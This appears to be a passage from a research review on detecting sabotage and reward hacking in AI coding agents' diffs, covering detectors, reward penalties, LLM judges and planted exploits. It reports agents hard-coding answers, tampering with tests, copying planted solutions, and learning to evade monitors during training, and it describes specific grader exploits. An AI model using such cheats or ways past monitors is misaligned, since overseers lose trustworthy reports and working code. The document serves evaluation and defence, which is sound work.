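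The first factor is diff statistics: lines added and removed, the number of files added, removed, modified and renamed, and the number of file types. A value counts as unusual if it is more than two standard deviations from the average for the project or the author. This rule can almost never flag a commit for being small. Suppose a project's commits add 60 lines on average, with a standard deviation of 150. The normal range is then −240 to 360 lines, so even a commit that adds no lines falls within it.

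Gonzalez and colleagues ran the tool on 100 JavaScript projects with no known malicious commits. It flagged fewer than 5 percent of commits in 99 of the projects and fewer than 1 percent in 56. They then tested it on 15 projects that each had a known malicious commit, and it found eight of those commits.

The low rate of flags in the first test can't be combined with the detection rate in the second, because the two tests used different thresholds. In the first, a commit had to break half of the rules to be flagged. For the second, Gonzalez and colleagues lowered this to a third and adjusted two other thresholds, choosing the values that worked best on the same 15 projects. The event-stream commit broke exactly a third of the rules, so it would not have been flagged under the first test's requirement.

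With the looser settings, the tool flagged 114 of about 2,350 commits across the 15 projects. Eight of these were known to be malicious, a precision of 7 percent. Some of the other flagged commits removed the malware, which can look as unusual as adding it. In minimap, an add-on for a text editor, the tool flagged 72 commits but missed the one that inserted advertising.

The kinds of files changed seem to have mattered more than the size of the change. All eight detected commits edited sensitive files, such as build scripts and dependency lists, and five also had unusual change properties. But honest developers also edit sensitive files. In Angular.js, a widely used JavaScript framework, 76 percent of the 34 flagged commits did so, often to update a dependency. Gonzalez and colleagues didn't test the change properties alone, so their study doesn't show how much these contributed.

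The sample also covers only three separate attacks, because 13 of the 15 projects had the same malware, Octopus Scanner, which spreads by changing build files in projects made with the NetBeans development environment. The detection tool found seven of those 13 infections and missed six. It detected two of the three attacks at least once. In seven projects the malicious commit was the first in the history, so there were no earlier commits to compare it with.

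### Predicting vulnerable changes when they are rare

More research has gone into predicting which commits introduce security vulnerabilities, whether or not the author intended them. One of the best-known tools, VCCFinder (Perl et al., 2015), uses a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of examples. Its inputs include the words of the commit message, lines added and deleted, the number of separate blocks changed, counts of C and C++ keywords, and the author's share of contributions. They also include the number of later changes to the same files, which is unknown when a commit arrives.

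*Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) tested eight models, including a replication of VCCFinder, using data from more than a million commits to Linux and FFmpeg. Earlier studies had often tested such models only on distinguishing commits that introduced a vulnerability from commits that fixed one. This study added the ordinary commits that a reviewer would also see.

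In the Linux test data, 922 of 157,961 commits, or about 0.6 percent, introduced a known vulnerability. If the fixes were the only other commits in the data, the share would be 922 of 2,613, or 35 percent. The study mainly used PR-AUC, the area under a plot of precision against recall. A random ranking gets a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of commits that introduced a vulnerability.

| Model, tested on Linux | PR-AUC, fixes only | PR-AUC, all commits | AUC, fixes only | AUC, all commits |
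|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.353 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lines added alone | 0.610 | 0.010 | 0.699 | 0.591 |
| Regression on the 14 metrics of Kamei and colleagues | 0.788 | 0.023 | 0.825 | 0.746 |
| VCCFinder (replication) | 0.809 | 0.013 | 0.867 | 0.588 |
| Average of the seven models tested on Linux | 0.805 | 0.016 | 0.853 | 0.641 |

The average PR-AUC fell by 98 percent on Linux, and from 0.833 to 0.091 on FFmpeg. Most of the drop on Linux comes from the rarity of vulnerable commits, since a random ranking's score also falls by 98 percent between the two Linux tests. The ordinary AUC, which rarity doesn't affect, fell much less, although the average model still became noticeably worse at ranking.

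When the test included all commits, the number of lines added alone predicted accidental vulnerabilities in Linux with an AUC of 0.591, well below the 0.725 that Zeng and colleagues found for ordinary bugs in other projects. So size is only a weak sign of these vulnerabilities, and this result doesn't show how well it would detect sabotage.

Common methods for handling rare cases helped only a little. Balancing the training data, as Kamei and colleagues did, raised the average PR-AUC on Linux from 0.016 to 0.062. The statistics are practical to collect. *VulGuard* (Nguyen, Tran-Duc and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tool extracted the data from both projects' histories in about 13 hours.

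The labels are another possible cause of the low scores. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of identifying which commits fixed vulnerabilities and which had introduced them. In the same 76,349 Linux commits, the number labelled as introducing a vulnerability ranged from 156 to 3,694, depending on the method. Two studies of the same project could therefore report rates of vulnerable commits that differ by a factor of more than 20.

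Tran and colleagues trained 840 models on 28 versions of the data from Linux and OpenSSL, an encryption library, and tested them on the most reliable labels they had. Changing the training labels made little difference to the PR-AUC, and the best combination averaged only 0.0235. The models were more useful for deciding which commits to review first. When reviewers could inspect between 5 and 20 percent of commits, the best combination found an average of 39 percent of the vulnerable ones, compared with the roughly 11.5 percent that random selection would have found.

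A model like this could help a security team with limited time, but the result covers only vulnerabilities that someone eventually found and fixed. In Tran and colleagues' data, about 28 percent of Linux vulnerabilities took more than five years to fix, so "safe" labels on recent commits are especially unreliable. Like SZZ's labels for ordinary bugs, these labels also don't distinguish sabotage from accidents, so a model could not learn the difference from them.

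### Comparing how two versions behave

Another approach is to run the old and new versions of a program and compare what they do. Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily to check commits and new releases for backdoors this way. Lily uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. For each input, it records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.

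Lily reports a possible backdoor only if an input meets two conditions:

- The combination of requests differs from every combination that the new version makes on a collection of ordinary inputs.
- The old version doesn't make the same combination of requests when it receives the same input.

The first condition prevents false alarms about new features that ordinary inputs also use. The second excludes strange behavior that the old version already had. In the vsFTPd attack, for example, a particular username made the server give the visitor full control of the machine. Ordinary logins to the new version don't do that, and neither does the same username in the old version, so both conditions hold.

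Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source projects, with ten minutes of fuzzing for each change and 20 repetitions. The backdoors came from a collection of real and artificial examples.

| | Tested with a backdoor | Tested without one | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 13 | 432 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Releases | 50 | 50 | 83% | 4.3% |

These results are much better than those of Anomalicious, although the two tools were tested on different attacks. Most of Lily's false alarms occurred in predictable situations, such as large merges. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have stopped the attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, a list that does not include the XZ Utils attack.

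Even this false-positive rate would be a problem if backdoors were very rare. If one commit in 10,000 contained one, about one alarm in 23 would be correct. That may still be acceptable, because Lily also shows reviewers where to look. Once the program's behavior has raised an alarm, Lily uses the diff to locate the problem by comparing the lines that changed with the code that ran during the suspicious behavior. For releases that differed by up to millions of lines, this narrowed the search to fewer than a dozen.

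Lily looks for backdoors, which are only one kind of sabotage. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor has to make requests to the operating system, because a program can't affect anything outside itself without them. Sabotage that makes a program return wrong results may not change those requests. The median function that discards duplicates makes the same requests as the correct one, so Lily would not flag it.

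### Known cases are the ones that someone caught

Confirmed cases of sabotage are scarce, and data about them is scarcer. Gonzalez and colleagues could find only 15 suitable projects, partly because developers often delete infected projects or remove malicious commits from their history. Kokkonis and colleagues could test a tool with 13 backdoored commits, but estimating how large such commits usually are would require many more.

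The known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude sabotage that nobody has noticed. If agents committed 50 small and 50 large acts of sabotage, and people discovered 10 percent of the small ones and half of the large ones, the known cases would consist of 5 small and 25 large. Someone studying them would conclude that 83 percent of sabotage is large, although the true figure is 50 percent.

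This bias also makes detectors look better than they are. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of large sabotage and 10 percent of small sabotage. If large sabotage makes up half of all cases but about 83 percent of known cases, the detector will catch about 68 percent of known cases but only 45 percent of all cases. If large changes hide sabotage more effectively, the known cases could instead make detectors look worse than they are. We can't tell from the known cases which is true.

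### Sabotage by AI agents

None of these studies tests whether diff statistics can detect sabotage by AI agents. The commit detectors and vulnerability models use the histories of projects written mostly by people, and Lily's test used known and artificial backdoors. Applying their results to agents therefore involves some guesswork.

The check that exposed the 2003 backdoor would probably not help with an agent that has permission to submit code, since its changes would have the usual approval records. An agent may also make hundreds of changes to a project, so it could spread the parts of a flaw over several diffs that look legitimate. But having many changes by the same model also gives investigators more to compare once they have found one suspicious case.

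With agents, researchers can know which diffs are harmful without waiting years for someone to find the flaws, because they can instruct a model to sabotage a task in an isolated copy of a project. They can also have the same model do the same task honestly. Comparing the two sets of diffs within each task would show whether the harmful ones tend to differ in size, deletions or choice of files, and in which direction.

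Such a test would need to include only sabotage that passes the project's own tests, because those would already catch the rest. It would also need to cover several kinds of harm, since a hidden login and a slightly wrong calculation may require very different amounts of code. A model told to sabotage code might still make different choices from one that does so on its own initiative, so a high score would be weaker evidence than a low one. If diff statistics failed on instructed sabotage, there would be little reason to trust them on sabotage that an agent had chosen and tried to hide.

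## What happens when an agent is trained against the flag?

So far, flags have only helped reviewers decide where to look. A company that trains its own agent can also lower the reward for flagged work. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The penalty should therefore discourage cheating that the detector catches, but cheating it misses keeps its full reward. As a result, training may teach the agent to avoid detection without stopping it from cheating.

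Jiang and colleagues calculated the reward for each attempt as R − λψ. R is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Here are four invented attempts at one problem with λ = 10:

| Attempt | R | ψ | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | +2.7 |
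| Honest, fails | 0 | 0.05 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| Cheat with a high score | 1 | 0.90 | −8.0 | −6.1 |
| Cheat with a low score | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0 | +1.9 |

The cheat with the lower detector score earns more than the group's average reward, so training makes it more likely. If no honest attempt had passed, it would have earned the highest reward in the group. The agent doesn't need to know that a detector exists. People who hide sabotage make it inconspicuous on purpose, but these two cheats may differ only by chance, and training still reinforces the one with the lower score.

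### Three detectors that read the final files

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the read-only version of their task, with the prompt that permitted hard-coding. At each training step, the model made eight attempts at one problem. Every 20 steps, it also attempted 60 problems outside the training set, and GPT-5.4 judged which passing solutions were cheats.

Over 120 steps without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of passing solutions were cheats, depending on the set-up, and 5 to 8 percent of all attempts passed honestly. With λ at 2 or 10, penalties based on the model's internal states cut the share of cheats to between 1 and 5 percent and raised honest passes to between 27 and 32 percent of all attempts.

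A reviewer with only a diff can't see internal states, so the results for three detectors that read the final files are more relevant here. All three used λ = 10. The cheating shares below are for passing solutions to the 60 outside problems, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The AUC is for passing attempts made during training.

| Penalty based on | Cheating share, steps 20–120 | Cheating share, steps 140–240 | AUC, steps 121–240 |
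|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 4.7% (2.9–6.8) | 19.8% (0.5–47.6) | 0.14 |
| All 22 features | 2.5% (1.5–3.5) | 1.2% (0.3–2.3) | 0.98 |
| 7 features of the solution file | 10.5% (2.3–24.7) | 4.7% (0.5–12.3) | 0.99 |

The word-based detector failed because, during training, the model largely stopped writing the comments that had named the shortcut in the original collection, but kept hard-coding the answers. The detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheats, and the penalty was now pushing the agent towards cheating. Of 344 cheats after step 120, the detector scored 339 below 0.5.

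Cheating returned to 46 percent of passing attempts during training. That figure is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which counts 344 cheats and 1,233 honest passes over the same steps, or 22 percent cheating. Averaging over training runs or leaving out duplicate solutions might explain the gap, but Jiang and colleagues don't discuss it. They trained with several random seeds, and most of the cheats came from a few of those runs, which is why the intervals are so wide.

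Other detectors would still have caught most of these cheats. Jiang and colleagues later applied the seven solution-file features to the same 344 cheats, and 89 percent scored above 0.5. An expected output stays in the code even when a comment is removed. A detector based on internal states, which was not used in that training, flagged 96 percent. A team that trains against one detector therefore has good reason to keep another out of the reward and use it to check whether cheating has stopped.

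The 22-feature detector remained effective for 240 steps when it supplied the penalty. The seven-feature detector's result is harder to interpret. More cheating got through, but the AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, so the agent hadn't learned to hide it. Since the other 15 features are useless with read-only tests, both detectors relied on the same seven and differed only in how they weighted them. The larger detector may have had better weights because it could attribute test tampering in its training data to the other 15 features. The intervals also overlap, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

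### When detection works and cheating continues

A detector can recognise nearly every cheat and still fail to deter cheating if the penalty's weight, λ, is too small. In one set-up, Jiang and colleagues added problems whose visible tests contained a wrong expected value, so no honest solution could pass. One of their internal-state detectors gave cheats an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts an average of 0.16. With λ = 0.5, a cheat still earned more on average (1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56) than a failed attempt (−0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08). Between steps 140 and 240, the detector had an AUC of 1.00, yet 95 percent of passing solutions to the outside problems were cheats.

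A heavy penalty can cause a different problem if it also falls on honest work. Another detector worked by asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and reading its internal states. With λ = 10, this detector deducted an average of 2 points from honest passing solutions late in the first 120 steps, twice the reward for passing. By step 360, 90 percent of attempts contained no code at all, leaving almost no cheating but also very little work. A version of the detector trained on more complete labels avoided this collapse.

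A test-edit flag would carry a similar risk in ordinary software projects, where honest work probably triggers it in 25 to 60 percent of pull requests. An agent trained against the flag might learn to leave tests alone even when the task requires changing them.

### Penalties and screening on LeetCode problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A loophole in the environment let the model replace the function that ran the tests with its own version. They didn't prompt the model to use the loophole, but every training run without a monitor ended in reward hacking.

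One study compared penalties, which subtract reward from attempts that a monitor flags, with screening, which leaves those attempts out of the training update. The monitors were an LLM judge and probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal states. With simple penalties, most training runs still ended in hacking.

To find out how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. An agent can learn to exploit a real monitor's mistakes because they follow patterns, which random mistakes lack.

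Random errors still weaken a penalty. In this environment, a solution earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing, and a flag cost 3. If the monitor's accuracy is a and the agent honestly solves a share s of the problems, the expected rewards are:

- Hacking: 0.5 + 3(1 − a)
- Honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

With s = 0.35 and a = 0.9, hacking earns 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25, matching the figures from Wong and colleagues. With a = 0.7, hacking earns 1.4 and honest work 0.65. Honest work earns more only when a is greater than 1 − s/2, which is 0.825 in this example. The threshold falls as the agent solves more problems honestly. Hacking was less common on easier problems, but this was true even without a monitor, when it took over in 60 percent of training runs on easier problems and all runs on harder ones, so the arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

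A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Four LLM judges performed about equally well on a preliminary test, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. In three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of the three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. Adding a second judge may therefore provide less protection than adding a detector that looks for something else, such as the solution-file features, which provided protection when the word-based detector failed.

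Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also made evasion more likely. With the heaviest penalty, 40 percent of training runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Screening stopped the model from shifting its internal states away from what the probe could recognise, but hacks the probe had missed from the start could still spread. Screening brought no benefit with LLM judges.

### Features a hack needs and features that accompany it

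The contrast between comments and hard-coded answers suggests distinguishing a hack's necessary features, which it can't work without, from incidental ones, which often accompany it but can change without affecting whether it passes.

| Hack | Necessary | Incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a failing test | A change to the test or the code that runs it | Size of the edit, comments |
| Hard-coding | The expected answers | Length of the code, comments |
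| Replacing the function that runs the tests | A new version of that function | Explanations around the code |
| Retrieving the answer | Nothing in the diff | Nothing reliable |

If training penalises a feature of the diff that a hack doesn't need, the agent can drop the feature and keep the hack. It has to give up that particular hack to avoid the penalty only when the hack can't work without the feature.

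*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies a case in which every hack requires a visible edit. The model receives one file with some numbers and a target, and another with the code that checks its answer. It has to combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target, and it can cheat only by changing the check or the problem. The most susceptible model cheated in 96 percent of its answers after ordinary training. When training penalized cheating, the rate fell below 20 percent, while the share of problems the model really solved kept rising.

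Khalifa and colleagues point out that a diff would catch every such edit. However, they based the penalty on whether the answer was really correct, so the experiment shows what a perfect diff check might achieve but doesn't test a real one. A flag on test edits would have caught nearly all of this model's cheats, which changed the checking code, but none of a second model's, which always changed the problem in the solution file instead. A penalty based only on the flag might push an agent from changing the checking code to changing the problem.

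The distinction explains the failure of the word-based detector well, but not the difference between the 22-feature and seven-feature detectors, which had the same information. It also doesn't explain why cheating continued under a detector with an AUC of 1.00, where the problem was the size of the penalty.

The LeetCode evidence is mixed. When Wong and colleagues trained against the LLM judge, explanatory text around the code became more common in hacks, as one would expect of a feature the hack doesn't need. But this text was only very weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, and the share of comments within the code didn't rise. The hack did need to replace the test function, which a parser could look for directly. The monitors in the study were probes and LLM judges, so the results don't show how well such a check would have held up.

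### Diff statistics as a penalty

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent against churn, deletion ratio or the test-edit flag. Jiang and colleagues ran a 60-step pilot with editable tests, but it was inconclusive. The solution failed the visible tests in 98.8 percent of attempts, and honest but wrong solutions were labeled as cheating.

If the distinction holds, penalizing churn would work poorly, because most hacks don't depend on a particular diff size. The agent could learn to write diffs of an acceptable size without becoming more honest. Penalizing the deletion ratio has the same weakness, except when the hack is itself a deletion. A penalty on test edits would probably reduce test tampering, but it wouldn't discourage hard-coding or answer retrieval, and it could make them more common, since they would become the most rewarding ways left to cheat.

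These predictions rest on small experiments. The 22-feature result comes from one small model trained for 240 steps, and the LeetCode study trained an even smaller model for 400 steps. Longer training might expose weaknesses in detectors that held up in these experiments. The agents also learned to evade detectors only through trial and error, since no one told them about the detector or asked them to avoid it. A more capable agent that worked out how its reward was calculated might find a detector's weaknesses much sooner.

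## What do other checks catch that diff statistics miss?

A check that doesn't depend on the diff can still catch an agent whose diffs look ordinary. Evaluators mainly do this by keeping the agent's changes away from the tests, running tests the agent hasn't seen, having a language model judge the run, or planting an exploit and recording whether the agent uses it.

| Check | What it sees | Cost | What it misses |
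|---|---|---|---|
| Diff statistics | Changed lines and file names | Milliseconds | Copied fixes and most cheats in source files |
| Protected or restored tests | Nothing; it cancels test edits | Very low after set-up | Hard-coding, copied fixes, files outside the protected set |
| Held-out tests | The program's behavior on new inputs | Someone has to write them | Copied fixes and anything the tests don't cover |
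| LLM judge | Code, the record of the run, or both | From one model call to several dollars a run | Plausible excuses, unfamiliar exploits, facts missing from the record |
| Planted exploits | Whether the agent opened the planted files | About a dollar a run in one study | Every exploit that nobody planted |

### Protecting and restoring tests

An evaluator can make the test files read-only, or let the agent edit them and restore the originals before grading. Either way, nobody has to decide whether an edit to those files was honest, because it can't affect the result. But this protects only the files on the evaluator's list. SWE-bench's grading program restores the test files named in the developers' own change, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that it leaves other files the agent has added. The nine-line pytest configuration exploit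 therefore still works.

Graders are safer in a separate environment that receives only the files the task asks for. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) estimated how much this would help, using 419 exploits that people had identified in agents' runs on 178 task packages. In 82 to 95 percent of the affected packages, depending on the problem, a separate environment would have stopped agents from reading protected files, altering files the grader relies on, passing the grader undeclared files, or supplying their own score. Read-only task files would have stopped about a third of the alterations. Blocking the network would have helped in only about 2 percent of the affected packages, although it matters much more when the answers are public, as in Cursor's audit.

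These are estimates from past runs, and agents might have found other routes. No form of isolation helped when the grader counted a crash as a pass, or when its test didn't capture the intended task. In one theorem-proving task, the grader ran separately and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the agent's proof file contained a setting that disabled the proof checker's central check, and the false proof received full marks.

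Fixing one weakness may also leave others. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that models told to look for exploits found at least one in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and that a single task often had several. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same total of 3,632 exploit runs across five benchmarks, but after another round of attacks and some manual checks, its final collection includes only 14 of those 89 tasks. The proportion of tasks counted as exploitable therefore depends heavily on how much proof is required.

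On a live project, restoring every old test would also reject honest work that changes the behavior those tests check. Maintainers can restore only the tests that the task shouldn't affect, or run the old tests in a separate copy and ask the author to explain each failure.

### Held-out tests and honest failure

Held-out tests can expose hard-coding that leaves the test files untouched, such as the hash table in SpecBench. But an honest mistake can also make a solution pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones, so Khalifa and colleagues had a language model look for copied test values or fixed answers before counting a solution as cheating.

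*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows how similar reward hacking and honest failure can look. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. Three scripted runs each had a visible score of 100 percent but handled only half of the orders correctly. In one, the agent made honest errors. In another, it marked unfinished orders as complete, and in the third, it removed them from the list.

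Kezendirane separated these cases by undoing the suspicious action and recalculating the score. Putting the removed orders back, or clearing the unsupported marks, cut the score to 50 percent. The honest run had nothing to undo, so its score stayed at 100 percent. The same check works for code when an agent has edited a test and the original can be restored. If the program passes the edited test but fails the original, the edit raised the score, though it may still have been an honest correction of a faulty test.

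The distinction matters when a company trains an agent or measures how often it cheats. It matters less to someone deciding whether to merge the code, because a program that fails a valid held-out test needs more work either way.

### Judging one run or several

A judge can read what a line of code does and, if it has the transcript, how the agent came to write it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on TRACE, a collection of 517 conversations between users and coding agents. Of these, 249 are honest and 268 contain one or more of 54 kinds of hack, including test tampering, tool misuse and code padded with comments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

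The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45 percent when it read conversations one at a time and 63 percent when it read them in groups. Deshpande and colleagues define this rate in their methods section as a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 for hacks and the F1 for honest conversations, but they sometimes describe the 63 percent as the share of hacks caught. On the full collection, a judge with no false alarms would score 45 percent if it caught one hack in eight, and 63 percent if it caught about 35 percent of them.

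The groups contained five or ten conversations, of which a quarter, half or 90 percent were honest. Most of the gain came from moving from one conversation to five. Judges were also better at identifying the kind of hack when more of the group was honest, probably because they had more normal behavior to compare it with. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when judging conversations one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points in groups of ten.

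Judges were much better at recognising test tampering than leaked information or misused tools, which they had to interpret in context. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user had accepted the result or the agent was open about it. The conversations were synthetic, so the scores may not carry over to real runs. Reviewers could still easily try judging several attempts at a task together.

### Why one judge scored 36.4 percent

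Zheng and colleagues gave a judge the task, the transcript and the final result for 40 real runs on 26 tasks. It was right 36.4 percent of the time on average over three trials, while random guessing would have been right about half the time. By majority vote, it missed 65 percent of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the honest ones.

The same approach did very well in *Terminal Wrench*, where GPT-5.4 distinguished exploit runs from honest ones with an AUC of 0.97. A prompt had told the agents to look for ways around the tests, and their reasoning often discussed the exploit. The honest runs had all succeeded, so the judge didn't have to tell cheating from failure. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning and comments, leaving only their actions and the results, the AUC fell to 0.92, and the share of exploits caught at a 5 percent false-positive rate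 fell from 82 to 44 percent. EvilGenie's short contest solutions were also easier to judge.

Zheng and colleagues had runs that included failed exploits, exploits that the agent tried and then abandoned, and honest runs on vulnerable tasks. The labellers could also check the grader's code, its records and the task's configuration. From these they could tell whether a file was off limits or whether a suspicious edit could have affected the score, which may not be clear from a transcript. In one task, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public repository and submitted them in the required format. Downloading reference data might have been legitimate, so the judge had to know what the files were.

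Zheng and colleagues conclude that transcripts alone don't carry enough information. That may be true of their sample, but a lack of information would normally push accuracy towards 50 percent, not below it. With only 40 runs, chance may explain part of the shortfall. The judge may also have defined reward hacking differently from the annotators.

Their own system, BenchShield, records what happens in the testing environment and asks several LLM judges specific questions about those records. It was right on 96 percent of the runs where it gave a verdict, or 84 percent of all runs if the 18 without a verdict count as errors. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 36.4 percent, because BenchShield was tested on different runs, and 34 of those 144 runs just executed the task's reference solution. The full audit cost $5 to $10 a run, but the part that checks only recorded events needed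 no language model and took less than two minutes.

A judge can also describe an exploit correctly without flagging it. In Kezendirane's order-matching task, an agent could raise its score by adding irrelevant orders to its list and completing those correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described this accurately but flagged none of 30 scripted examples, even when its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. With the full transcript, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 examples in the second round and none of 25 honest look-alikes. However, its explanations described actions that hadn't happened, so its success may not carry over to other exploits.

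A program with two rules caught all 14 attempts by a real agent at the two exploits that Kezendirane had defined in advance, and it wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. Gemini caught nine of the attempts and also flagged one honest failure. The program had an advantage because its rules matched the definitions used to assign the labels. For a known exploit with a precise definition, a rule takes less compute than a judge such as Gemini and can be more reliable.

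### Planting an exploit

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a way to cheat into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this approach with text-based games, and Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied it to 89 command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put the reference solution and the hidden tests in a folder named `admin`, and a monitoring program recorded every attempt to open them.

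Five models attempted each task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid hacking | Told to avoid using an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
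| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second column the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but doesn't know which loopholes exist. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini opened the files more often with it than without. In one run, Gemini copied the reference solution straight into place, which a reviewer could detect from the access record but not from the diff.

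But opening a file isn't always cheating. The folder's README gives the files' purpose but has no rule against reading them, so in some of the runs without a warning, the agent may just have been exploring the folder. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The figures in the other columns are better evidence of misconduct.

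Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds on reward hacking because the monitor can't detect other exploits. The bounds apply only to these modified tasks, since ordinary projects rarely leave the answers in a nearby folder. A model's rate on one kind of exploit also doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. Four of the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of *ImpossibleBench* tasks but on no more than 2 percent of EvilGenie's. Of those four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

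The experiment took 2,225 runs and cost about $2,500. The results can help a company choose a model or write better instructions, but they can't show a reviewer whether the agent acted honestly in a particular diff.

### One pipeline, from tests to people

Suppose a company wants to review 2,000 changes that its agent made on tasks with held-out tests. It first saves the agent's original diff and the record of the run. It then copies the submitted source files into a clean environment, restores the protected tests and runs them. Tampering with the tests no longer helps a change pass, but the saved diff still shows the attempt.

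Rules that take little compute then check the original diff for deleted or skipped tests, new files that configure the test runner, calls that end the program early, and test answers copied into the source. Cut-offs for size and deletions can depend on the project and the type of task. If the company wants to count attempts, the rules also run on changes that failed the restored tests.

Held-out tests are the next check. Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter so that fewer changes need judging. A failure means the change needs attention, but it doesn't show the cause.

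Say the rules and held-out tests flag 300 of 2,000 changes. The company sends all 300 to an LLM judge, along with 170 chosen at random from the other 1,700. The judge gets the diff, the transcript, the test results and a list of the files the agent wasn't supposed to open or change. If the agent made several attempts at a task, the judge reads them together. At BenchShield's price, judging these 470 changes would cost between $2,350 and $4,700, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 for all 2,000.

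People review the cases that the judge labels as cheating or leaves undecided. They also read some of the randomly chosen changes without seeing the judge's verdict, because otherwise nobody would notice what it had missed.

### Estimating the missed cases

In this invented example, people confirm 30 cheats among the flagged changes and two in the random sample:

| | Changes | Judged | Confirmed cheats | Estimated cheats |
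|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 1,700 | 170 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | 470 | 32 | 50 |

Each change in the random sample represents ten unflagged ones, so the two cheats found there suggest about 20 among all the unflagged changes. The flags therefore caught roughly 30 of 50 cheats, a recall of 60 percent. If the company had reviewed only the flagged changes, as in *FrogNano*, it would have known the flags' precision (10 percent) but not their recall.

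The sample has to be random. If reviewers picked the unflagged changes that looked suspicious, they might find more cheats, but they couldn't multiply the count by ten to estimate the total. UK AISI estimated how often its monitor misses cheating by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. This is useful for known exploits, but it leaves out the kinds that people also overlook.

Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 71 missed cheats, so recall could be from about 30 to 93 percent. Even if the sample had contained no cheats, the 1,700 changes could still have included about 30. A company that reviews changes every month can combine its samples to narrow the range, as long as the agent and the rules stay the same.

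The estimate also assumes that the judge and the reviewers recognise the cheats they read. Zhong and colleagues found that judges caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on self-contained problems, but a much smaller share on SWE-bench. If the judge missed half of the cheats in the sample, the real number of unflagged cheats would be about 40. Reviewers can measure and correct for this error by reading part of the sample without seeing the judge's verdict.

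### What still gets through

A fix that the agent remembers from training can pass every check, because the code is correct, the tests pass, and the transcript may show no search or download. A fix that the agent looked up can also pass if the record leaves out the relevant command or network request. Evaluators can at least plant answers to see how readily a model looks for a solution when one is available.

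Wrong code can pass if it looks reasonable and the held-out tests don't cover the case it gets wrong. A judge accepted the Django change in *ImpossibleBench*, and three of Claude's partial methods passed every held-out test in *EvilGenie*.

An unfamiliar exploit can get past the rules because no rule covers it, and past the judge because it looks like harmless extra work. Sabotage that acts only on a rare input can also pass if the judge and the human reviewer both miss the fault. The random sample doesn't solve these problems, because a reviewer who can't recognise a bad change will count it as honest.
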